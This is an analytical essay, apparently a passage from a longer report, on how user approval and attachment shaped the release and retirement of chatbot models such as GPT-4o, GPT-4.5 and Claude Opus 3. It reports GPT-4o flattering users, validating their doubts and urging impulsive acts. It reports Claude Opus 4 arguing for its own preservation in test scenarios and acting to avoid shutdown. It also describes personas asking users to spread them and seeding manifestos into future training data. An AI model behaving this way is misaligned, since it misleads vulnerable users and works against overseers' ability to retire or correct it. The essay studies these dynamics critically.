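OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good A/B test results against the unease of a few experts. Its decision-makers could have stopped the update, but by the company's own account it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

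The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users were pleased in the moment, which is what the extra reward had trained the model to achieve. A model that has learned to flatter people will usually do well in such a test.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon began to make fun of the update. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

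Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

### The version that came back

OpenAI said in its first account that the restored version had "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, an update from late March. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the two reporters, OpenAI rolled back no further than GG because it didn't want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Capability was thus another selection pressure, and it kept in use a version known to flatter people.

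The episode shows that a candidate can be approved for release because users like it, even when it works against their interests. It is weaker evidence about the role of retention, because users also preferred HH's answers and the offline evaluations looked good. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have released HH without the better return rate. The A/B test also didn't measure attachment, and liking a model for a few days is very different from grieving over it.

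The public reaction also complicates the attachment argument, because users themselves mocked HH's flattery and got the version withdrawn within days. But ridicule works best on flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot. HH's praise for soggy cereal was easy to laugh at, while GG, whose flattery was milder, went back to hundreds of millions of people. If developers withdraw only the versions that embarrass them, the remaining versions may be just flattering enough to be liked without being mocked.

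### Growth without much gain in ability

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests that users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025. According to the article, ChatGPT showed people two answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

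Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that had received a lot of this training showed little improvement in OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But one person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump, according to Mint. GPT-4o contributed to big increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026).

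If these accounts are right, GPT-4o owed much of its success to being likeable, since the versions trained hardest on users' preferences were not much cleverer. The evidence comes mostly from the reporters' unnamed sources, and no one has published the figures behind the "wow" bump. Daily use can also rise for reasons unrelated to a model's manner, such as new features or publicity.

Millions of comparisons a day also provide far more information than a few A/B tests a year, so most of the optimisation for users' approval probably happened during training. The release gate mattered because it let the resulting model through.

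### What OpenAI says about retention

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to measure retention by tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become "an important measuring stick", according to the two reporters. The Decoder's later summary overstates the original article's claim by presenting return rates as the decisive measure of success.

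In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It contrasts this with measuring success by time spent or clicks, and says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Chai's experiment showed that longer conversations don't necessarily bring more people back. So a company that selects for return visits has less reason to prolong conversations than one that selects for time spent chatting.

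But people return for different reasons. One woman may ask ChatGPT for a recipe every evening, and another may be unable to sleep until she has said goodnight to it. Both count as daily users. OpenAI infers from return visits that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for the first woman but not for the second, who is the kind of user the attachment argument is about.

The inference is safer for some products than for others. OpenAI also watches retention when it looks for faults in Codex, its coding tool. Programmers can usually check whether their code runs, and they can switch to a rival product if it doesn't, so a fall in retention there probably means something has broken.

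Much less is public about how Anthropic, Google or Meta use retention when choosing between versions. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, often prompts users to rate its performance, but these ratings measure satisfaction rather than return visits, and they don't show how Anthropic decides which version to release.

### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI probably would not have done this if it released only the models users found most agreeable, so other considerations can outweigh agreeableness.

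In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, saying that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the announcement. By their account, Turley wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

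Suppose half of ChatGPT's weekly users return on a given day. If the number of weekly users stays the same, increasing daily users by 5 percent means raising that share from 50 to 52.5 percent, which five updates could do by adding half a percentage point each. A manager with this target could therefore care a good deal about differences as small as the one in the sample-size calculation.

The memo is good evidence of what the company wanted, if the employees described it accurately. It doesn't show that OpenAI released or rejected any particular version because of the target. OpenAI could also have met the target by attracting new users or adding features. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reports that a November update made the model warmer and better at following instructions. The timing is consistent with the target having influenced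 that update, but people had been complaining since August that GPT-5 felt cold, so OpenAI had reason to make the change anyway.

Code Orange was the middle level on OpenAI's scale of urgency, between yellow and red. At the beginning of December Altman declared a Code Red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, such as advertising. Schechner and colleagues reported that he asked in a memo for "better use of user signals", which meant relying more on the kind of feedback that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. They say Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of this feedback and could now benefit from it.

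The commercial pressure continued into 2026. ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and subscriber losses were still a problem, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### What the lawsuits have added

Lawsuits filed in 2026 make stronger claims about OpenAI's motives. Florida sued the company and Altman in June. According to the Miami Herald, the state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

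Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Arizona accuses the company of building a chatbot that imitates compassion and keeps people, including minors, talking for longer, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them. Many private plaintiffs have also sued. One woman claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement through persistent memory, displays of empathy and sycophantic answers, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. An unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts the total at around 80 suits.

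Florida's complaint gives one side's account, and no court has yet ruled on its allegations. Except for claims about the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but has no direct knowledge of them. The opening part of the complaint relies largely on news articles and OpenAI's own publications, so it adds little independent evidence about release decisions.

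These cases could become more informative as they proceed, because each side in an American civil case can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial. Lawyers could ask for HH's A/B test results, including its return rate, and for the messages in which the Model Behavior team objected to HH.

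## Can users who defend a model keep it in service?

A retention test counts every user once, so a user who would barely notice losing a model counts as much as one who would grieve for months. Protest gives more weight to strong feelings, because people who care more write more letters, sign more petitions and talk to more journalists. It also comes later, usually after the company has announced that it will withdraw the model.

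### Why a few people can outweigh millions

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little. An industry may lobby for a favour that costs each consumer only a few cents. No consumer will spend a day fighting over that, so the industry can get its way even if consumers lose more in total than it gains.

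A company that goes by complaints may keep a model even when retiring it would leave people better off overall. Suppose retiring a model would take away something worth $20 a month to each of 100,000 users. It would also free computers that make the chatbot slightly faster for 100 million other people, an improvement worth 5 cents a month to each of them. The gains would total $5 million a month and the losses $2 million. But the people gaining 5 cents are far less likely to write to the company than the users losing $20, so most of the messages it receives would oppose the retirement.

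Olson's theory also predicts difficulties for the campaigners. If the company brings the model back, every fan can use it, including those who did nothing. One more signature hardly changes the odds, so people will mostly take part when it is cheap or when they find it satisfying in itself. The campaign for GPT-4o fits this fairly well. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, but only thirty-odd came to a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on February 28, 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. (Most signatories presumably lived too far away.)

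Another economist, Albert Hirschman, wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". GPT-4o's defenders tried both. Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes a user who threatened to cancel a subscription, though no one has published how many people did cancel. When Altman appeared on a live podcast in February 2026, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays a report by WIRED.

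Cancellations cost the company money directly, but a customer can only cancel once, and afterwards the company has less reason to listen to her. Petitions and publicity matter to the company only if they damage its reputation or persuade it that cancellations will follow. Investors can put pressure on executives, but they may well prefer the company to stop spending money on an old model.

### Six months for GPT-4o

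OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested immediately. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and within days paying users could choose the model again. He also said OpenAI would decide when to retire GPT-4o by watching how many people used it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

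On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a newer one. It said that its newer models now had better personalities and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and the petition didn't change its decision.

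Paying users therefore kept GPT-4o for another 190 days, while free users lost it for good in August. The protest may not have gained all of that time, because a company that planned the retirement carefully would have given some notice anyway. OpenAI later gave users of o3, one of its reasoning models, 90 days' notice. If it had done the same for GPT-4o in August, the protest would have gained about 100 days. Anthropic gave developers 189 days' notice before it retired Claude Opus 3, one day less than the extra time paying users had with GPT-4o.

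Protest worked in August and failed in February, but so many things had changed in between that we can't tell which of them mattered most. The August removal surprised people and affected those who relied on GPT-4o for their work as well as those who loved it. It was also easy to reverse, since OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers. By February, subscribers had had six months to try the alternatives, and several families had sued OpenAI over GPT-4o.

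The users' devotion may have counted against the model. Altman didn't address GPT-4o's retirement directly on the podcast, but he said that relationships with chatbots were "something now we got to worry about more". VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that they fought its retirement. The campaign alone doesn't show this, since people also fight to save libraries and nobody concludes that the libraries have manipulated them. But if a company's executives accept the critic's reasoning, a passionate petition gives them another reason to retire the model.

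### What the 0.1 percent leaves out

Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that 0.1 percent of daily users could be about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The true number may be higher. If half of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025 used it on a given day, 0.1 percent would be 250,000 people.

Campaigners disputed the percentage in a petition they launched on February 2, 2026, pointing out that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent is a share of all users, including those who had no access to the model. If one user in twenty pays, that is equivalent to 2 percent of paying users. A company might hesitate to annoy 2 percent of its subscribers, although the other 98 percent had still chosen other models.

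According to the petition, ChatGPT had also for months switched people to GPT-5 automatically, so they had to switch back by hand. If so, the figure depends on people's willingness to keep switching back as well as on which model they preferred. A company can reduce a model's usage by putting it behind a paywall and at the bottom of a menu, then cite the low usage as a reason to retire it. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, but its count wasn't a fair comparison of the two models.

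GPT-4o also remained only partly in service. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT answered some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. This affected some of the conversations that GPT-4o's defenders cared about most. Turley said the switching was a safety measure, and QbitAI reports that OpenAI continued it despite a new petition.

### The end of developers' access

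Developers could use GPT-4o for longer, but their access is ending too. The version closest to the one in ChatGPT left the API in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. OpenAI scheduled the original version, from May 2024, for removal on October 23. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI's deprecations page lists January 14, 2027, as the last day for the two remaining versions. OpenAI announced that date only three months ahead, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The page gives no reason for the shorter notice.

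By then GPT-4o will have outlasted its replacement, GPT-5, which is due to leave the API on December 11, 2026. Attachment is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini leave on the same day as GPT-4o and hardly anyone is attached to those. Businesses have probably built software on all four models that would be tedious to rewrite. OpenAI also tells developers that they can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A large firm might pay for that, but few people who miss a companion could afford to.

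The campaign has continued, with smaller demands. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported 21,900 signatures a few days after the February retirement. By October 11 the petition had 23,930, only about 2,000 more. The February petition, which asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights for non-commercial research, had 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the version from March 2025, the month OpenAI released the mildly flattering update GG. Failing that, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete them. According to QbitAI, OpenAI had not responded by October.

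### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, is the most detailed study of the August protest. Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14, 2025, and two researchers read every post and labelled its themes. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a friend, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks; 6 percent did both. All or most of the remaining posts fitted none of the study's ten labels, so we learn little about what they meant.

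*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models treat vulnerable users, suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Attachment was indeed the more common theme in Lai's sample, but one user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal as "a huge blow to business", a complaint people make about any tool they depend on.

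Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a public campaign, and concluded that OpenAI's removal of choice was a crucial factor. A program searched each post for words about losing choice and for the language of rights, such as "consent". Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6 percent. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

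The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 51.6 percent amounts to 16 posts. The two word lists may partly detect the same complaint, since someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on her is already close to claiming a right. Because every post came from the campaign's hashtag, the data can't show why some disappointed users joined the campaign and others didn't. Lai acknowledges that the associations may not be causal and that people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience.

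The posts came from only 381 accounts, or about four posts each. Olson would expect something like this, since the people with the most to lose contribute the most. A company reading the hashtag could easily mistake a few hundred very active users for a much larger group.

Lai found few posts about moving to another chatbot. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests that people who think of a companion as inseparable from one company's model feel unable to leave, so they can only protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that by February some users were trying to build their own version of GPT-4o through the API, although this still left them dependent on OpenAI.

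### Does attachment leave developers less time to change a model?

Even failed protests could matter if they make developers afraid to change or retire a popular model. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that emotional attachment quickly narrows the "governance window", the period in which a company or regulator can still change a model's behaviour without serious political or commercial consequences. If this is right, a fault in a much-loved model may be far harder for a company to correct after a year than in the first month.

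Naito collected 150 posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, about GPT-4o's removal, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. Over 90 percent came from X. About 78 percent of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38 percent of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships.

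A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have other causes. People who discuss AI on X in Japan may differ from those who discuss it in English, and the search terms may have picked up different kinds of post in each language. Naito sorted the posts with the help of GPT-5, the model that users were complaining about. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the two sets of labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But it also reports that the two sets disagreed on 18 percent of posts, which with these categories implies a kappa of roughly 0.7, still a respectable level of agreement.

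More importantly, none of this measures the governance window. The posts show how people felt for two days, not what OpenAI would have done if those people had cared less. Naito also briefly compares earlier episodes, including one in 2023 when users of the companion app Replika protested its restrictions on romantic roleplay. In these cases people reacted more strongly to changes in models they were attached to. But Naito judged the level of attachment in each case without measuring it, and a strong reaction doesn't show that the company lost control. A proper test might compare how long developers take to make similar changes to models with more and less devoted users.

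Later events count against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI began diverting sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o less than two months after the first protest, and retired the model from ChatGPT less than five months after that. Naito's more modest suggestion, that companies may keep such models for longer than makes technical sense, fits these events much better. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August, then kept offering it for six more months, until February, mostly to the people who were keenest on it. That was a long delay if the model was harming some of them, as the lawsuits allege.

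### GPT-4.5 went with less noise

GPT-4o is a single case, and an unusually famous one. The table compares it with three other models that companies retired in 2026.

| Model | Fate in the chat app | Notice | Main reasons the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Removed February 13 | 15 days | Better alternatives; 0.1% daily use |
| GPT-4.5 | Removed June 27 | 30 days | Limited use |
| o3 | Removed August 26 | 90 days | Limited use |
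| Claude Opus 3 | Kept for paying users after retirement | 189 days (for developers) | Character, popularity, research value |

GPT-4.5 had admirers too. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* reported its retirement, and it-daily's *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints* reported that many users were disappointed. By then only paying users who had turned it on in their settings could use it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the company was retiring older models with limited usage to serve its newest ones better. Cost was probably a large part of the reason, since GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest and most expensive model when the company decided in April 2025 to withdraw it from the API.

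Even so, GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for more than four months after GPT-4o left, without a campaign of similar size to keep it. o3, which people valued more for solving hard problems than for companionship, lasted longer still. GPT-4o left on the same day as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT "by popular demand" because developers liked it for coding. If users' devotion were the main thing keeping models in service, GPT-4o should have outlasted the others. The models differed in age, cost and purpose, so the order doesn't prove that devotion had no effect, but any effect was too weak to outweigh those differences.

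### Why Claude Opus 3 stayed

After retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic kept it available to all paying users of its chat app and to developers who apply for access. Anthropic also asked the model about its preferences in what the company calls a "retirement interview", and set up a blog for the model in response to the answers.

In its November 2025 commitments, Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Some users lose a model they value, and researchers can no longer study it easily. The model might have interests that retirement harms, which Anthropic considers the most speculative of the four. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its preservation when it faced replacement. When it had no other option, it took misaligned actions to avoid being shut down.

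These concerns apply to other models as well, so they explain why Anthropic wants to treat retirement carefully but not why it chose Opus 3. Cost explains only why Anthropic keeps so few old models. Anthropic says Opus 3 stood out for its character. It describes the model as honest, emotionally sensitive, playful and fond of philosophical monologues, and says these traits made it both interesting to study and "beloved by many users". Timing probably helped too, because Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process under the new commitments.

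Anthropic mentions no protest among its reasons, but it says that some of Opus 3's admirers worked at the company. Attachment among employees may be more effective than a petition. GPT-4o's defenders had to persuade executives from outside, whereas an employee who loves a model can speak up in the meeting where her colleagues decide its future. She can influence the decision without the organising that Olson thought so difficult.

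In this case, users' affection may also have helped to preserve a comparatively safe model. Anthropic says that Opus 3 was its most aligned model when it came out in March 2024, though this is the developer's own judgement and compares Opus 3 only with the company's earlier models.

Between Opus 3's retirement in January 2026 and the beginning of December, Anthropic withdrew seven more models from its API, and it has scheduled Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement on January 22, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists no exception for any of them, but it also omits the exception made for Opus 3. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also published a pilot support page for users moving to a new model, after Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses in its retirement interview included a request for more help for users who had come to value a particular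 model.

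## How do the traits of a well-loved model reach later models?

Breeding from the woolliest sheep produces a woollier flock only if lambs take after their parents. Similarly, if a new chatbot model starts from scratch, users' fondness for the previous model has no effect once the old one is retired.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a developer always releases a version that is one point more endearing than the average candidate. The next batch of candidates keeps a share *h* of the released model's lead over a neutral starting point. After *n* generations, the released model's lead is

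1 + *h* + *h*² + … + *h*^(*n*−1)

| Share inherited (*h*) | Lead after one generation | After five | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | No limit |

If new models inherit none of the previous model's appeal, the developer makes the same choice every year and the models never become more endearing than they were after the first round of selection. Even if they inherit 50 percent of the gain from each round, endless selection only doubles the effect of a single round.

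Developers can pass a model's traits to its successors by deliberately copying its popular manner, reusing old ratings, or training new models on its answers. Users can also pass traits on by posting conversations that later end up in training data. Nobody knows the value of *h*, and it probably differs between traits.

### Copying on purpose

OpenAI has said that it did the first of these. When it announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that feedback from the paying users who liked the model's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The changes included settings for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

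A developer can change a model's manner without training it. A week before that announcement, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Traits passed on this way are easy to remove, because the company only has to delete the new instructions.

It is less clear how much of GPT-4o's character carried over to the newer models. OpenAI published no measurements, and it had a reason to stress the similarities because it was trying to reassure people who were about to lose GPT-4o. Many were not reassured, and Fortune reported in February that users were rebelling partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. A developer that copies traits on purpose can also choose which ones, and might keep the warmth while trying to leave out the flattery.

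### Ratings that outlast the model

A company can keep using its records of what users liked after retiring the model those users rated. For example, a developer can use a record of which of two GPT-4o answers someone preferred to train a reward model years later, and that reward model can teach a chatbot with entirely different weights to give the kinds of answers GPT-4o's users liked.

The users who rate a model's answers may be unusual. If 1 percent of users are so fond of the model that they each rate 20 times as many answers as each other user does, they supply about 17 percent of the ratings. People who stopped using the model because they disliked its manner no longer rate its answers.

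This route is plausible but poorly documented. OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update confirm that the company trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But they came out before GPT-5, so they can't show whether the same ratings helped to train GPT-4o's successors.

### The goblins

The evidence is much better for training on older models' answers, because of an odd episode described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors.

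OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which it had trained the model to adopt using a reward for playful language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff checked, this reward unintentionally tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, which makes these mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

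The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy's answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then reused some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it later found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

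So a trait that OpenAI had rewarded in one persona appeared in a later model that didn't have the persona. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which had access to the training data and little reason to invent something so embarrassing. But it doesn't fully separate the possible causes. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so it may have learned some of the habit afresh.

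Goblins are also unusually easy to catch. Staff noticed a strange word, counted it and filtered it out of the data. A slight tendency to agree too readily has no particular word to search for. A reader of Lopez's study, discussed below, pointed to an experiment in which a "student" model acquired its teacher's preference for owls from what looked like strings of random numbers. (The effect depended on the two models starting from the same base model, so it matters more for a company's own successors than for its rivals' models.)

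Traits can also pass between companies this way. The small open models that Yang and colleagues studied were trained partly on commercial models' answers, so a model could pick up a commercial chatbot's manner even if its own makers had never tested that manner on users.

### Nova and Stella

A chatbot's personality can also reach later models through pretraining, because the internet now contains many conversations with chatbots and articles about them. Some assistants have mistakenly named OpenAI as their developer, presumably because they were trained on so much text in which an assistant does so.

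In March 2025 an AI safety researcher argued that this creates a selection pressure on personas, and illustrated it with two characters, "Nova" and "Stella". Users kept meeting chatbots like Nova, which said they wanted to go on existing, asked the user to spread the word, and chose the name Nova unusually often. Stella is hypothetical. Like Nova, it believes that it is conscious, but it tells the user that it isn't, and asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it again.

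Suppose two AI characters, Nova and Stella, each appear in 1,000 conversations. If users post one in ten of the Nova conversations online but only one in a thousand of the Stella conversations, the training data for later models will include a hundred conversations with Nova and one with Stella. Those models will then imitate Nova more easily, and users will have heard of Nova and may go looking for it. Stella might be just as common today, but we would see little evidence of it because its users rarely post their conversations.

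This pressure favours characters that people talk about publicly, whether or not they love them. A companion that thousands of people quietly adore leaves little text for later models to learn from, whereas a chatbot that frightens a journalist may be written about enough for its traits to persist. Attachment helps a persona persist this way only when the attached users publish, as GPT-4o's users did.

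Frightening characters have a longer record than well-loved ones. "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became notorious in 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 texts from 12 models, mostly ones trained after Sydney became famous. One of its two methods was simply to tell the model "You are Sydney". The resulting character may not be very close to the original, since much of what models have read about Sydney is other people's commentary.

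A chatbot can play a character such as Barack Obama when a user asks without being inclined to play it unasked. Developers also train models away from unwanted characters after pretraining. There is good evidence that later models know the Sydney character, but much weaker evidence that it affects how they usually behave.

Later models can also resemble earlier ones without inheriting their traits. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, an essay discussed below, recalls asking early GPT models to invent a character and pick a name they would be likely to guess again in a later session, with no memory of the first. The commenter says Nova was one of the results. If so, the name may keep recurring partly because it is an obvious choice for a model.

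### Lopez's search through Reddit

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, looked for AI personas that were spreading online. She went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, because she worried that an AI assistant might distort the results. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware and wrote constantly about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of unity and growth. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

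The users pass these characters on in two ways. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar character in a fresh conversation. A "spore" is a longer description of a particular character, which lets a user revive it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, she reported that about 30 percent of the cases led to a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a long manifesto. Many of the manifestos were openly intended to reach the training data of later models.

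The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o. There were almost none before January 2025, although the model had been available since May 2024, and they multiplied at the beginning of April. Lopez therefore attributes them more to the March 27 update than to the overly flattering one that OpenAI withdrew a month later. The March update is apparently the version that OpenAI's staff called GG, which the company put back into service. About half of the accounts she was following stopped posting about the Spiral after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

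Lopez's method could find only people who post, so it would miss users like Stella and contented users who keep the relationship private. One reader argued that there could plausibly be more than a million affected people if they post as rarely as everyone else. Lopez's cases also can't show how often GPT-4o had this effect on its users. She cites an estimate that it was answering 65 percent of ChatGPT queries, so we would expect most cases to start with it even if all the models were equally prone to this. The sudden rise in April suggests that popularity isn't the whole explanation. We also don't know how many of the accounts would have gone quiet anyway, since most enthusiasms fade.

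Lopez judged most cases harmful, mainly because the characters reinforced false beliefs. She worked from posts and a few transcripts and didn't interview the users systematically. A commenter complained that her account was like describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it to be true. Someone who thinks a suffering mind needs their help has an ordinary reason to post its messages. Lopez replied that people can act from decent motives and still be harmed by something that lives off them.

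A more serious problem is that the Spiral may not need to be inherited. According to SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech article based on reporting by The Verge, people can bring about a similar state in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data end in August 2024, before the first case Lopez knows of, so it can't have learned the Spiral from these users' posts. Another of Lopez's readers compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion carries very little information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. Similarly, the seeds may only trigger something many models have picked up from the same mystical and science-fiction writing. The manifestos could still affect later models, but there is no good evidence that they have.

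### What is it that spreads?

Lopez called these personas parasites when they harmed their users. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas asks what we would predict from biology if we took that comparison seriously. On this view, the replicator is a pattern of text that can bring out a persona in one model after another and lead people to pass the text on. The persona is more like a symptom that helps the text spread, as a cough helps spread a virus.

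We therefore can't judge the pattern by how nice the persona is. A chatbot may express sincere affection, or sincere distress at its coming retirement, and still be part of a pattern that harms the people who spread it. Sincerity might even help the pattern spread, if people respond to it.

A parasite that takes more from its host can often reproduce faster, but it may kill the host before it has spread. How much harm it can afford depends on how it travels. Douglas applies this to the routes by which personas spread:

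| Route | Comparison in biology | Harm to users that the route tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationships with one user | Close contact | Low |
| Users promoting the persona online | An intermediary that carries the parasite | Higher |
| Posts that enter training data | Contaminated surroundings | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Close contact between AIs | Unclear, because no human has to stay well |

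The first row is the hopeful one for the attachment argument. A companion persona keeps a user only if he stays well enough to return, so it loses him if it puts him in hospital. Long relationships may therefore favour personas that do their users some good. This pressure doesn't apply in the same way to a persona that spreads through a manifesto its user uploads, because the manifesto can stay online even if the user later comes to harm.

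But this reasoning is only partly reassuring, since casinos also earn the most from customers who keep their jobs. Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as possible while leaving their users just able to function, and the theory doesn't rule them out.

### Have distinct strains appeared?

Douglas also predicted that within about a year the personas would split into strains suited to different routes. Some would be good at keeping a relationship going for months, and others would spread quickly on Reddit or Discord and then die out. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

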